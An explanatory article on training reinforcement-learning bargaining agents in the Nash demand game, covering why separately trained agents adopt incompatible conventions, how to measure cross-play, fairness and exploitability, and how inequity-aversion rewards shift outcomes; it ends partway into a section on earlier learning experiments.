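# Training AI bargaining agents to reach fair and mutually compatible splits

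## The demand game and why separately trained agents fail to agree

A bargaining agent is a computer program that negotiates for a person or organisation over a price, a delivery date or a share of some joint profit. Developers can train one by reinforcement learning, in which the program plays many practice games and shifts towards the moves that earned it the most reward. It often practises against a copy of itself or another program that learns beside it, but after release it meets agents trained elsewhere. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two companies that separately train negotiating systems and deploy them without explicit coordination. Both companies would gain from a deal, but their agents may have learned incompatible ways of dividing the gains, in which case neither company gets anything.

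### The rules and the equilibria

In a demand game, two players each name a share of a fixed total at the same time. If the shares fit within the total, both players get what they named. Otherwise, both get nothing. In the running example, the total is 100 coins. If the players demand 60 and 40, they get those amounts. If they demand 50 and 40, they also get what they named, and the remaining ten coins go to nobody. If they demand 60 and 50, the demands add up to 110, so both players get nothing.

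The game goes back to the mathematician John Nash, who set out two ways to solve a bargaining problem in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950). One is to list the general properties a solution should have, and the other is to model the negotiation itself as a game in which each player acts alone. The demand game is part of that negotiation model in the version Nash published in 1953. Researchers still use it with few changes. Guy, Homolová and Gaj (2022), in *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game*, had two learning agents play it over many rounds, with whole-number demands from 1 to one less than the total. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes it among its tests of language models, with 100 tokens in place of coins. Overdemanding is easy to find in such tests. In a transcript in *Representational Similarity and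 Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), Phi-3-medium, a small language model that Microsoft released in 2024, demanded $0.45 of a dollar while the other player demanded $0.75.

A pair of demands is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing its own demand alone. For example, suppose two players demand 73 and 27 coins in a 100-coin game. If the first player asks for 74 instead, the demands total 101 and it gets nothing. If it asks for 72, it gets one coin less. The second player likewise can't gain by changing its demand from 27. The same reasoning applies to every pair of demands that sums to 100, so under the whole-number rule that Guy and colleagues use, the game has 99 equilibria, from 1 and 99 to 99 and 1. (If players may also demand all 100 coins, there is another equilibrium in which both do so and get nothing, since neither can do better by changing its demand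 alone.) A player that cares only about its own coins has a reason to complete whatever split the other side expects, but the rules alone give it no reason to expect one split over another.

*Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020) quotes Nash's admission that the demand game has in general "an infinite number of inequivalent equilibrium points". To choose among them, Nash blurred the edge of the game, so that players still get something when their demands slightly exceed the total, but the payoff tapers off quickly as the demands grow. As the blurring shrinks to nothing, the equilibrium that remains is the split that maximises the product of the two players' gains, which for 100 coins is 50/50. Duman and Trockel show that this result depends on blurring the game symmetrically. If the payoff tapers faster for one player than for the other, the same procedure leads to an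 unequal split, and a suitable choice of weights leads to any efficient split in which both players get something. With a weight of 0.6 on the first player, for instance, the 100 coins divide 60/40.

For most purposes three demands are enough: 40, 50 and 60. The table gives the agent's payoff and then the partner's.

| Agent's demand | Partner demands 40 | Partner demands 50 | Partner demands 60 |
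|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 50 | 40, 60 |
| 50 | 50, 40 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The three remaining equilibria are 40/60, 50/50 and 60/40. Each can serve as a convention, a settled pattern of demands that works for agents who share it.

### How a learner settles on a demand

*Computational Performance of Deep Reinforcement Learning to find Nash Equilibria* (2021) describes reinforcement learning as an educated form of random simulation. The program tries random moves and infers from the results which strategy yields the highest payoff, given the history it has seen. The method does not guarantee that this strategy is optimal. Where a game has several equilibria, the paper suggests, the learner ends at whichever one is learnable. Guy and colleagues' agents use a simple form of inference from past results. Each agent counts how its partner reacted to its moves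 in each situation, updates the counts after every round, and treats them as probabilities for what the partner will do next.

A made-up example with the 100 coins shows how much the outcome can depend on chance. At the start of training, both agents choose among 40, 50 and 60 at random. A demand of 40 always fits and earns 40. A demand of 50 fits two times in three and earns 33 on average, and a demand of 60 earns 20. Both agents therefore drift towards 40. But the more often the partner demands 40, the more an agent can gain by demanding more. Suppose the partner has demanded 40 in 70 percent of games, 50 in 10 percent and 60 in 20 percent. Demands of 40, 50 and 60 now earn 40, 40 and 42 on average, so the agent should move towards 60. If the partner instead demands 50 in 20 percent of games and 60 in 10 percent, they earn 40, 45 and 42, and the agent should move towards 50. A small difference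 in the partner's early trial moves has changed the agent's direction. Once one agent mostly demands 60, the other earns most by demanding 40, and from then on neither gains by changing its demand.

*Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) reviews evolutionary models of almost the same game, with 10 units and demands of 3, 5 or 7, and reports that the equal demand of 5 is more likely to evolve than the unequal ones. This is a tendency across many populations, so it does not guarantee that any one training run will end at an equal split. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024) gives conditions under which an online learning algorithm reaches an unequal split even when nothing in the data favours either side. Its bargaining game has several rounds, and the proposer and responder both get zero if they never agree.

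The split can also depend on how the two learners treated each other during training. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks on a negotiation with alternating offers over a surplus that shrank with delay. At first the side making the offers earned more. After about 1,600 rounds of training, the accepting side began to let negotiations collapse, both sides' rewards dropped sharply, and the offering side then conceded a fairer amount. Alternating offers give a player chances to punish that a single simultaneous demand does not. But the fairer offers in Chang's runs were a response to one partner's willingness to walk away, which a partner from another run may not have learned.

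### Succeeding alone and failing together

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partner it was trained beside. Cross-play means testing separately trained agents together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In two-player versions of those games, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players don't need a shared convention. In bargaining, however, the result depends on whether the two demands are compatible.

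Suppose that two companies each run self-play on the 100-coin game, and that the program tells each player whether it is in the first or the second seat. In one company's run the first seat learns to demand 60 and the second 40. In the other's the first seat learns 40 and the second 60. Each run divides all 100 coins in every game, and each company has every reason to think that training worked. Now seat the first company's agent first and the second company's agent second. Both demand 60 and both get nothing. Swap the seats and both demand 40, so each gets 40 and 20 coins are left on the table. Over the two seatings the agents collect an average of 40 coins between them, out of 100. (This too is an illustration.)

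Because the agents can tell which seat they are in, they can settle on a 60/40 convention. A single agent that could not tell, and always made the same demand against its exact copy, would do best by demanding 50. The seat labels are arbitrary, so either seat can end up with the 60, depending on the training run.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, shows the same fault in a simpler game, where two players score 1 if they send the same symbol and 0 if they do not. If one training run settles on one symbol and another run on the other, both runs get perfect scores but a pair with one player from each scores 0. This failure can't be detected by averaging the scores of the separate runs. Hu and colleagues trained agents on a game with ten levers, where two players get a full point for choosing the same lever among the first nine and slightly less for both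 choosing the tenth. Self-play agents earned the full point in training but failed entirely to coordinate with agents from other runs. In the cooking game of *OvercookedV2* (2025), self-play agents learned to signal by putting an ingredient on the middle counter. The signal did not work with unknown partners, and the agents stalled or kept delivering the wrong recipe. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn in separate runs to swerve left or right, and would crash half the time when they met.

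In all of these games the players want the same thing and don't mind which lever it is. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two chess players greeting each other, where one offers a handshake and the other a fist bump, though both would have been happy with either. But players dividing 100 coins care which split they agree on, because 60/40 and 40/60 are worth very different amounts to each of them. Stastny and colleagues reserve the term "bargaining problem" for games like this, which have several efficient equilibria over which the parties have conflicting preferences.

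Their experiments used a training method called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in which each learner takes account of how its own behaviour will affect the other's learning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the one obvious good outcome, agents from separate runs cooperated when they met. The other game, a repeated choice between two concerts, added a conflict over which outcome to choose. If both players choose Bach they get 4 and 1, if both choose Stravinsky they get 2 each, and if they choose differently they get nothing. Separate runs converged on different efficient outcomes, and agents from different runs often failed when paired. The concert game shares the demand game's key feature, two workable agreements that favour different players, but it is not strictly a demand game because it has no counterpart to the pair who both ask for 40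 and leave coins behind.

### Scoring an agreement

Which agreement an agent should reach depends on the disagreement point, the pair of payoffs the two sides receive if they reach no agreement. In the running example, each side gets zero. Garrido-Merchán notes that the designer of a learning system has to specify this fallback but usually leaves it implicit. The frontier of efficient payoffs is the set of outcomes in which neither player could get more without the other getting less. With 100 coins, the frontier is every split that uses all the coins, so a split that gives each player 40 lies inside it.

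A welfare function is a formula that scores an outcome by both players' payoffs. Write *u* and *v* for the two payoffs and *c* and *d* for the corresponding disagreement payoffs. The common choices are these:

- the sum, *u* + *v*, which gives a 60/40 split a score of 100;
- the minimum, the smaller of *u* − *c* and *v* − *d*, which gives it 40;
- the product, (*u* − *c*)(*v* − *d*), which gives it 2,400.

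An equal split has a sum of 100, a minimum of 50 and a product of 2,500. The minimum and the product are both highest at this split. The sum is 100 for every split that wastes no coins, so it penalises waste but doesn't favour an equal division over an unequal one.

The disagreement point can change these answers. Suppose the first player has another buyer and gets 20 coins if the talks fail. A 60/40 split now gives each player a gain of 40 over its fallback, for a product of 1,600. The equal split gives gains of 30 and 50, for a product of 1,500. If two developers both maximise the product but only one knows about the other buyer, they would train their agents towards different splits.

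Whether the game is symmetric also matters. Stastny and colleagues call a two-player game symmetric if, whenever the players can reach the payoffs (*a*, *b*), they can also reach (*b*, *a*). The 100-coin game is symmetric. Such a game always has an equilibrium that treats the players alike, and it stands out as one they can coordinate on. An asymmetric game may have no equilibrium that stands out in this way. If each coin is worth only half as much to the second player, and the disagreement point is zero for both, the same three splits score as follows (again as an illustration).

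| Split of coins | Payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 60, 20 | 80 | 20 | 1,200 |
| 50/50 | 50, 25 | 75 | 25 | 1,250 |
| 40/60 | 40, 30 | 70 | 30 | 1,200 |

Each formula now has a different best split. If one developer trains for the sum and another for the minimum, their agents can both end up demanding 60, and each developer can defend the choice on principle. The concert game of Stastny and colleagues has the same structure. Going to Bach together maximises the sum of the players' payoffs, going to Stravinsky maximises the minimum, and choosing between them with a fair coin toss that both players can see maximises the product of their expected payoffs. Stastny and colleagues then test what happens when agents with rival welfare functions meet.

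However, learners can fail to coordinate even when the game is symmetric. Stastny and colleagues remark that unmodified LOLA would also fail in the symmetric version of the concert game. A developer can see the even-handed solution, but ordinary training gives an agent no particular reason to look for it.

### What a good agent would have to do

The developer of a bargaining agent probably wants it to reach fair splits. A split is fair if it meets some stated standard, which is 50/50 for the symmetric 100-coin game. The agent should also reach agreement with partners it never trained with, which requires compatible demands. Finally, it should not let a greedy partner take more than a fair share just by asking. An agent with a fixed demand can meet one of these aims and fail another.

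An agent that always demands 40 reaches an agreement with every partner in the table. But the partner's best response, the strategy that earns it the most against this agent, is to demand 60, so the agent gets an unfair split against any partner that has worked out its strategy. Two agents that always demand 40 waste 20 coins.

An agent that always demands 50 gives its partner no reason to be greedy, because demanding 60 against it earns nothing and the best response is 50. It always reaches the fair split with a partner that also demands 50. But it gets nothing when it meets an agent that learned to demand 60 in a successful run of self-play. In a single round, it cannot distinguish that agent from a greedy one, since it sees only the demand of 60. An agent that always demands 60 is even harder to exploit, because its partner's best response is 40. However, it gets nothing with partners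 that demand more than 40, and its agreements with the rest are unfair.

Mixing the demands eases the conflict by letting the agent agree with some strangers who ask for more than half, but the agent then averages less than half against fair ones. Suppose that the agent demands 40 in 80 percent of games and 50 in the rest. A partner that always demands 60 now reaches agreement four times in five and averages 48 coins, which is still less than the 50 it would get by always demanding 50. Against a partner that always demands 50, however, the agent averages 42 coins, when a fixed demand of 50 would have earned it 50. Stastny and colleagues regard the tension between flexibility and exploitability as fundamental, and found that more flexible agents failed less often but were more open to exploitation by partners who refused to compromise.

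A developer can intervene in several ways. The developer can change the reward so that an unequal split is worth less to the agent than the coins it receives, or train the agent with partners that follow different conventions, since an agent that has met only one will rely on it. Changing the players' labels from game to game prevents a convention from depending on which player is labeled first. Developers can also agree on a rule for dividing the surplus before any of them starts training. If the agents meet more than once or can react to each other's offers, the developer can also shape how the agent responds to its partner's behavior.

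## Measuring fairness, compatibility and exploitability

One number isn't enough to tell whether any of these changes worked. Developers usually train several agents with each method, pair them all with one another, and compare the results with what each agent earned with its own training partner. They then train a new partner to get as much as it can from each agent.

### Filling the cross-play matrix

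Training depends on chance, for example in which moves an agent happens to try first. A seed is the number that fixes these chance events, so running the same code with a new seed produces a new agent. Suppose half of all runs settle on 60 for the first seat and half on 60 for the second. Two runs will then share a convention half the time, so a developer who trained only two agents might see no failure. With eight runs, the chance of all matching is one in 128. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained eight agents for each version of their code and found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several distinct values, some of which a small sample can miss.

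The cross-play matrix has a row for each agent in the first seat and a column for each agent in the second, and each cell holds the pair's average result. On the diagonal, both players come from the same training run, so those cells give the self-play score. The other cells give the cross-play score. Wolski and colleagues subtract the cross-play average from the self-play average and read a large gap as a sign that the agents depend on arbitrary conventions from training. Each cell in their matrix needs only one number because the players share one reward, but a bargaining matrix needs both players' payoffs.

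The next table shows an example with three agents, each with a fixed demand. The entries are the coins the row agent receives, and the last column averages its results with the other two agents.

| Agent always demands | Against 40 | Against 50 | Against 60 | Cross-play average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The agent that demands 50 comes last because one of the two strangers it meets demands 60. If the developer left that stranger out, the agent would come first.

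In this example, the gap between self-play and cross-play doesn't reveal which agents are incompatible. Counting both players' coins, the three self-play pairs collect 80, 100 and 0, an average of 60. The three mixed pairs collect 90, 100 and 0, an average of 63. Cross-play scores slightly higher even though the agents that demand 50 and 60 never reach a deal. A small gap is a good sign only if the agents also do well in self-play, and Wolski and colleagues discarded 11 of their 22 versions for poor self-play before comparing the rest. Ratios have the same weakness. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) divides cross-play by self-play to group similar partners, and sets the ratio to 1 when both are zero, since both agents have failed in the same way. By that rule, two agents that always demand 60 would count as perfectly compatible.

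Averages over all pairs also need care because each agent appears in many pairs. In one of the versions that Wolski and colleagues kept, three of the eight agents were noticeably weaker than the others, and at least one of them appears in 18 of the 28 possible pairings. Results that share an agent are not independent, so Wolski and colleagues use each agent in only one pairing per version when they estimate the uncertainty of a score.

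It is harder to tell whether agents from one developer's code can stand in for agents from different developers. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) distinguishes cross-play between agents from the same algorithm from cross-play between agents from different ones. Wolski and colleagues tested a case in between, where everyone uses the same method but implements it differently, varying details such as the learning-rate schedule and the number of network layers. Agents from the same version scored 4.89 together on average, and agents from different versions scored 4.85, which is not a meaningful difference. However, the test covered only one cooperative game and assumed that all parties had agreed on one training method, other-play. Two companies may also disagree about what split is fair, so a bargaining matrix should also pair agents trained for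 different fairness rules.

### Training a partner to exploit the agent

Cross-play tests an agent only with the partners the developer thought to include. To look for worse partners, the developer stops training the agent and trains a new partner solely to maximize its own payoff. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that fixing one player turns the game into a single-player problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning can then search for a best response.

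The search may miss the best response. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) trained new selfish learners against fixed agents in a coin game. Players gain a point for any coin they pick up, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player two points. The learners quickly learned to exploit an agent that always cooperated. Against a selfish agent, they also learned to grab every coin, but much more slowly, because the trained agent reached the coins before a beginner could. If that run had ended early, the selfish agent would have looked harder to exploit than it was.

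*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) trains ten new opponents for each seat, plays 100,000 games with each, and keeps the strongest. It treats the result as a lower bound on exploitability, comparable only with results from the same amount of training. This bound can be well below the true value. In a large poker game, an opponent trained by Timbers and colleagues won only 69 percent of what a perfect opponent could have won from a player that always calls.

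In poker one side's gain is the other's loss, so the partner that earns the most also does the most damage. This is not true of the demand game. A partner can do the most damage to an agent demanding 50 by demanding 60, but then it gets nothing either, so a learner would soon stop. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) therefore defines an agent as exploitable if a partner can earn more than its own fair payoff with a strategy that keeps the agent below a chosen fair value.

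For the 100 coins, take 50 as the reference share and subtract what the agent gets when its partner plays a best response. The three fixed demands come out as follows (as an illustration):

- An agent that demands 40 meets a demand of 60 and keeps 40, so its exploitability is 10.
- An agent that demands 50 meets a demand of 50 and keeps 50, so its exploitability is 0.
- An agent that demands 60 meets a demand of 40 and keeps 60, which is 10 above the reference, so its exploitability is −10.

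By this measure, the agent that demands 60 is the safest of the three. But the test assumes a partner that has had thousands of games to adapt to the agent, and most strangers will have had none. If a stranger demands 50, the agent gets nothing. If two developers both choose their agents by this score alone, both agents will demand 60 and earn nothing when they play each other.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also measure how much a partner gains by cooperating with the agent instead of cheating it, which reveals the fault. In the demand game, this could be the partner's payoff from demanding 50 minus its payoff from demanding 60. Against the agent that demands 40, the difference is −10, so the partner does better by being greedy. Against the agent that demands 50, it is 50. Against the agent that demands 60, it is zero, because the partner gets nothing whether its demand is fair or greedy.

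### When it pays to yield

How an agent should respond to greed depends on how common greed is. Suppose that a fraction *p* of partners demand 60 and the rest demand 50, and that the agent can't tell them apart in advance. If it demands 50, it reaches a deal only with the fair partners and earns 50(1 − *p*) on average. If it demands 40, it reaches a deal with everyone and earns 40. Demanding 60 earns nothing, since no partner asks for 40 or less. An agent that cares only about its own coins therefore does better to yield when

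40 > 50(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 0.2.

The yielding threshold for this agent is 20 percent, meaning that it earns more by demanding 40 coins than by holding out for 50 once more than 20 percent of its partners demand 60. If 10 percent demand 60, holding out earns an average of 45 coins, compared with 40 for yielding. If 30 percent do, holding out earns 35. The threshold is low because the agent loses only 10 coins by demanding 40 from a fair partner, but gains 40 by doing so with a greedy one.

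An agent with a fallback payoff can accept a higher risk that talks fail. If it gets 20 coins whenever they fail, demanding 50 earns an average of 50(1 − *p*) + 20*p*, where *p* is the probability of failure, and the threshold for *p* rises from 20 percent to about 33 percent. A developer can also move the threshold without changing the game, by changing what the agent's reward counts. The baseline for judging such a change is 20 percent.

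Yielding is risky because partners also learn. If many agents yield, more of their partners are likely to learn to demand 60, which gives the agents even more reason to yield.

### Scoring agents with different fairness rules

If a developer scores every pair of agents by one welfare function, agents that follow another lose marks even when they follow their own perfectly. In the concert game of Stastny and colleagues, two agents that always go to Bach are cooperating, and so are two that always go to Stravinsky. Scoring by the lower of the two payoffs gives the Stravinsky pair full marks and the Bach pair half marks, while scoring by the sum gives the Bach pair full marks and the Stravinsky pair only 4 out of 5.

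Stastny and colleagues' normalised score allows for this. The developer first lists the acceptable welfare functions. For each function *w* on the list, the developer computes

(*w*(result) − *w*(disagreement)) / (*w*(best) − *w*(disagreement)),

where "best" is the outcome that scores highest by *w*. The normalised score is the largest of these fractions. With the sum and the minimum on the list, both concert pairs score 1, and a pair that goes to different concerts scores 0.

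Researchers used the score in a coin-collecting game where full cooperation favours one player. They applied it with two functions, the sum of the players' earnings and that sum less a penalty for unequal earnings. Two agents trained for the sum scored 0.82 together, and two trained with the penalty scored 0.95. When an agent trained for the sum played one trained with the penalty, the pair scored 0.12 in one assignment of roles and 0.92 when the roles were swapped. The average, 0.52, hides this difference, so a developer should keep both results in the matrix.

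The normalised score measures whether agents cooperated under some accepted rule, not how evenly they split the gains. In the 100-coin game, if maximising the sum of payoffs is an accepted rule, a 60/40 split and a 99/1 split both score 1. Two agents that each demand 40 coins score only 0.8, although they get equal amounts. A developer who wants equal splits has to report the split as well as the score.

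### Treating the choice of method as a game

A developer also has to decide which partners matter most. In *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Wellman (2024) treat the choice of training method as a move in a larger game, or meta-game. Each player picks a method, and the payoffs are what the resulting agents earn when they play each other. They compare 17 methods, three of them simple fixed rules, on a negotiation game called Deal or No Deal. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pool of items. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, but they value the individual items differently. If they never agree, both get zero.

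Li and Wellman took ten seeds per method and simulated 20,000 games for each pair of agents. Then they drew ten seeds for each method at random, with repeats allowed, averaged the payoffs into a 17-by-17 table and calculated scores from it. They analysed a million such tables, and the spread of the results indicates how much a ranking depends on chance in the choice of seeds.

One score is a method's average payoff against all the others, weighted equally. Another is its regret, which is how much a player loses by using that method instead of the best available one when the partner chooses methods according to an equilibrium of the meta-game. The two scores can rank methods differently. In one version of the negotiation, a self-play method with added search ranked third by average payoff but eighth by regret. Li and Wellman prefer regret because an equal-weight average counts success against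 weak opponents that an agent is unlikely to meet.

Two of the fixed rules tested in Deal or No Deal are Tough, which never accepts an offer and always asks for what suits it best, and Soft, which accepts anything. Tough is the best response to Soft. When delay did not reduce the payoffs, Tough averaged 4.0 points and Soft 3.8, and every learning method did better than both. When delay did reduce the payoffs and the talks could break off at any time, Tough fell to 2.7 and Soft rose to 4.4. Always demanding 60 in the demand game carries much the same risks, although players there cannot make counter-offers as they can in Deal or No Deal.

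When a game has several equilibria, an agent's regret can depend on which one is used to measure it, a weakness Li and Wellman acknowledge. They use the equilibrium that spreads its choices most widely. For the three fixed demands (again as an illustration), this would be a population in which two-thirds of agents demand 40, two in fifteen demand 50 and one-fifth demand 60. Every demand earns 40 on average in that population, so all three have zero regret and the score doesn't distinguish between them. In the equilibrium where everyone demands 50, an agent that demands 60 has a regret of 50.

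### Common misreadings

A high self-play score isn't enough to show bargaining skill, though either company in the earlier example could have thought it was. But an agent that does well with its own copy can also do well with other agents. In Li and Wellman's tests, the method with the lowest regret was often the best response to itself.

Averages that leave out failed deals overstate how well greedy agents do. An agent that always demands 60 averages 60 coins per completed deal, however rarely it completes one. Measures of inequality can also make greedy agents look better than they are, even when they include every game, because a failed deal leaves both players equal at zero. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes choosing negotiators from a pool of over 100 by several standards, including the highest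 own payoff, the highest joint welfare and the lowest inequality. Two agents that never agree would get the best possible score on inequality. An evaluation therefore needs to report the agreement rate alongside the split and count failed deals as zero in the average payoff.

The test pool can also resemble the training pool too closely. DiGiovanni and Tewari note that evaluations typically leave out "bully" strategies, which commit to an unfair bargain, such as keeping 60 of the 100 coins, and wait for the other side to give in. Some recent tests of language models do include difficult partners, such as the hostile sellers in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) and the greedy agents in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025).

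Even testing against a varied pool of opponents can miss weaknesses that a trained opponent would find. In a 13-card bidding game, Holeček and Lisý saw no difference in win rates when their new agents played the older ones directly. Opponents trained to beat each agent won an average of 0.17 points against the best new agent and 0.36 against its older counterpart.

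## Adding inequity aversion to the reward

A developer can steer an agent towards fair splits by subtracting a penalty from its training reward whenever one player gets more than the other, without changing the rules of the game. Economists call a dislike of unequal payoffs inequity aversion. The usual formula for it comes from *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999).

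Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain, among other things, how people play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder interested only in money would accept any positive offer, so a proposer could safely offer almost nothing. But in the experiments they collected, responders often refused low offers. Of all offers, 71 percent were between 40 and 50 percent of the money, and fewer than 4 percent were below 20 percent.

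### The formula

If the agent's payoff is *u* and its partner's is *v*, the agent's reward is

*u* − *a* · max(*v* − *u*, 0) − *b* · max(*u* − *v*, 0).

The envy weight *a* is the penalty for each coin the agent is behind, and the guilt weight *b* is the penalty for each coin it is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is between 0 and 1 and no larger than *a*, since people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead.

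All the calculations on the 100 coins below are illustrations. With an envy weight of 0.75 and a guilt weight of 0.5, the agent's rewards in the running example are as follows.

| Agent's demand | Partner demands 40 | Partner demands 50 | Partner demands 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 32.5 | 25 |
| 50 | 45 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The players still receive the same coins. The largest number in each column is also in the same place as without the penalty, so the best reply to 40 is still 60, the best reply to 50 is 50, and the best reply to 60 is 40. All three conventions therefore remain, and two training runs can still settle on different ones. Larger weights can change this, but envy and guilt have different effects.

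### How much envy it takes to rule out a split

Suppose the players divide the whole surplus and the agent gets a share *s* of less than half. Its partner gets 1 − *s*, so the agent is behind by 1 − 2*s* and its reward is *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*). If they fail to agree, both get zero, there is no inequality, and the reward is zero. The deal is therefore better than no deal only when

*s* > *a*/(1 + 2*a*).

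Fehr and Schmidt derive this as the smallest offer a responder will accept in the ultimatum game. An agent in a demand game can't refuse an offer, but it can get the same result by demanding more than the other agent's demand leaves.

With an envy weight of 0.75, the smallest acceptable share is 0.75/2.5 of the 100 coins, or 30 coins. If both players have this weight, the efficient splits that remain equilibria run from 30/70 to 70/30. A weight of 5 narrows each player's share to about 45.5–54.5 coins. The threshold approaches one half as the weight grows but never reaches it. If players can demand any whole number of coins, only a weight above 24.5 rules out every efficient split except 50/50.

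With only the demands 40, 50 and 60, an envy weight above 2 is enough. An agent facing a demand of 60 then gets more reward from letting the deal fail than from accepting 40. This is far more envy than people typically show. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives typical human estimates of 0.6 to 1.0 for envy and 0.2 to 0.3 for guilt. At those levels of envy, the smallest acceptable share is 27 to 33 coins, so an agent with human-like envy would still accept 40. The paper measures a language model's envy by finding the lowest offer the model accepts more than half the time, which amounts to solving the threshold formula for the envy weight.

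High envy in both agents has the side effect of making mutual demands of 60 an equilibrium. Neither agent can improve its reward by changing its demand, because 50 still fails and 40 now earns a negative reward. This equilibrium is fragile, since an agent loses nothing by drifting from 60 to 50, after which its partner has a reason to demand 50 too. If only one agent has high envy, it becomes a tougher bargainer, because the convention that gives it 40 disappears while the one that gives it 60 survives.

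These thresholds also depend on both sides getting zero when talks fail. Suppose the first player could instead get 20 coins from another buyer. With an envy weight of 0.75 and no guilt, the first player now needs at least 38 coins. The second needs only 24, because failed talks would also leave it with less than the first, so the penalty for inequality has strengthened the player who already had the better fallback.

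Envy doesn't change an agent's behavior if the agent can't stop an unequal deal. Fehr and Schmidt consider a market in which several sellers compete to offer one buyer the largest share. Each seller knows that someone will accept an unequal deal anyway, so even a strongly inequity-averse seller does best to outbid the others, and the buyer ends up with everything. When other researchers ran this market in four countries with nine bidders, it reached that outcome after about five or six rounds.

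### What guilt changes

A guilt weight *b* below 1 does not change which splits are equilibria in the demand game. Suppose the agent demands 60 coins and its partner demands 40. If the agent demanded 50 instead, its partner would still get 40, and nobody would get the other ten coins. The agent would lose ten coins and its guilt penalty would shrink by 10*b*, so its reward would rise only if *b* were above 1. If the agent demanded more than 60, the deal would fail and its reward would drop to zero.

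In the ultimatum game, by contrast, every coin the proposer gives up goes to the responder. Giving up one coin therefore narrows the gap between them by two, and the proposer gains from sharing when the guilt weight *b* exceeds one half. Fehr and Schmidt predict that a proposer with *b* above one half offers an equal split, while one with a lower *b* offers as little as the responder will accept. Developers therefore shouldn't expect a guilt weight that produces equal offers in an ultimatum game to produce equal splits in a demand game.

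Guilt can still affect which equilibrium the agent learns. Suppose that, early in training, the partner demands 40 with probability *q* and 50 otherwise. Demanding 60 succeeds only against 40 and earns *q*(60 − 20*b*) on average. Demanding 50 always succeeds and earns 50, less a penalty of 10*b* whenever the partner demanded 40, which averages 50 − 10*bq*. Demanding 60 is therefore better only when

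*q* > 50/(60 − 10*b*).

Without guilt, demanding 60 gives the agent a higher reward than demanding 50 only if its partner demands 40 more than 83 percent of the time. This threshold rises to 88 percent with a typical human guilt weight of 0.3, and to 91 percent with a weight of 0.5. If the partner demands 40 in 85 percent of games, a selfish learner moves towards 60, while a learner with a guilt weight of 0.5 stays at 50. The effect is modest, but a learner that keeps demanding 50 at this stage gives its partner less reason to settle for 40.

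### Holding out against greedy partners

Envy also changes when it pays to yield. As before, a fraction *p* of partners demand 60 and the rest demand 50. An agent that demands 40 now scores 40 − 20*a* with a greedy partner and 40 − 10*a* with a fair one, because even the fair partner ends up ten coins ahead. The average is 40 − 10*a* − 10*ap*, while demanding 50 still earns 50(1 − *p*). Yielding is better when

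*p* > (1 + *a*)/(5 − *a*).

This gives 20 percent when *a* is zero, as found earlier for a selfish agent, and about 41 percent when the envy weight is 0.75. The next table lists the yielding threshold and the most a partner could take in an efficient split without making the agent prefer no deal. It assumes that players can demand any amount.

| Envy weight | Smallest acceptable share | Most the partner can take | Yielding threshold |
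|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 16.7 | 83.3 | 26% |
| 0.75 | 30 | 70 | 41% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 50% |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | never yields |
| 5 | 45.5 | 54.5 | never yields |

A higher threshold leads to more failed deals. If 30 percent of partners demand 60, a selfish agent yields and collects 40 coins in every game. An agent with an envy weight of 0.75 holds out for 50, fails to agree in 30 percent of its games and averages 35 coins. Holding out still earns it a higher training reward than yielding, which would score only 30.25. A developer should therefore measure the result in coins, because the training reward doesn't show the coins lost through these refusals.

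In return, the developer gets an agent that is harder to exploit, because it learns to demand 50 where the selfish agent learns to demand 40. This protection depends on the training partners. If half of them demand 60, both agents learn to yield, and an envy weight of 0.75 no longer helps.

### Learners in demand games

De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, gave this reward to learning agents that played a demand game over 100 units. They set envy at 0.6 and guilt at 0.3, and added a second stage in which an agent whose reward was negative could cancel the deal. By the threshold formula, each agent should insist on at least 27 units. Each agent kept a bell curve of possible demands. In every round it compared the result of its average demand with that of a random draw from the curve, and shifted the curve towards whichever did better.

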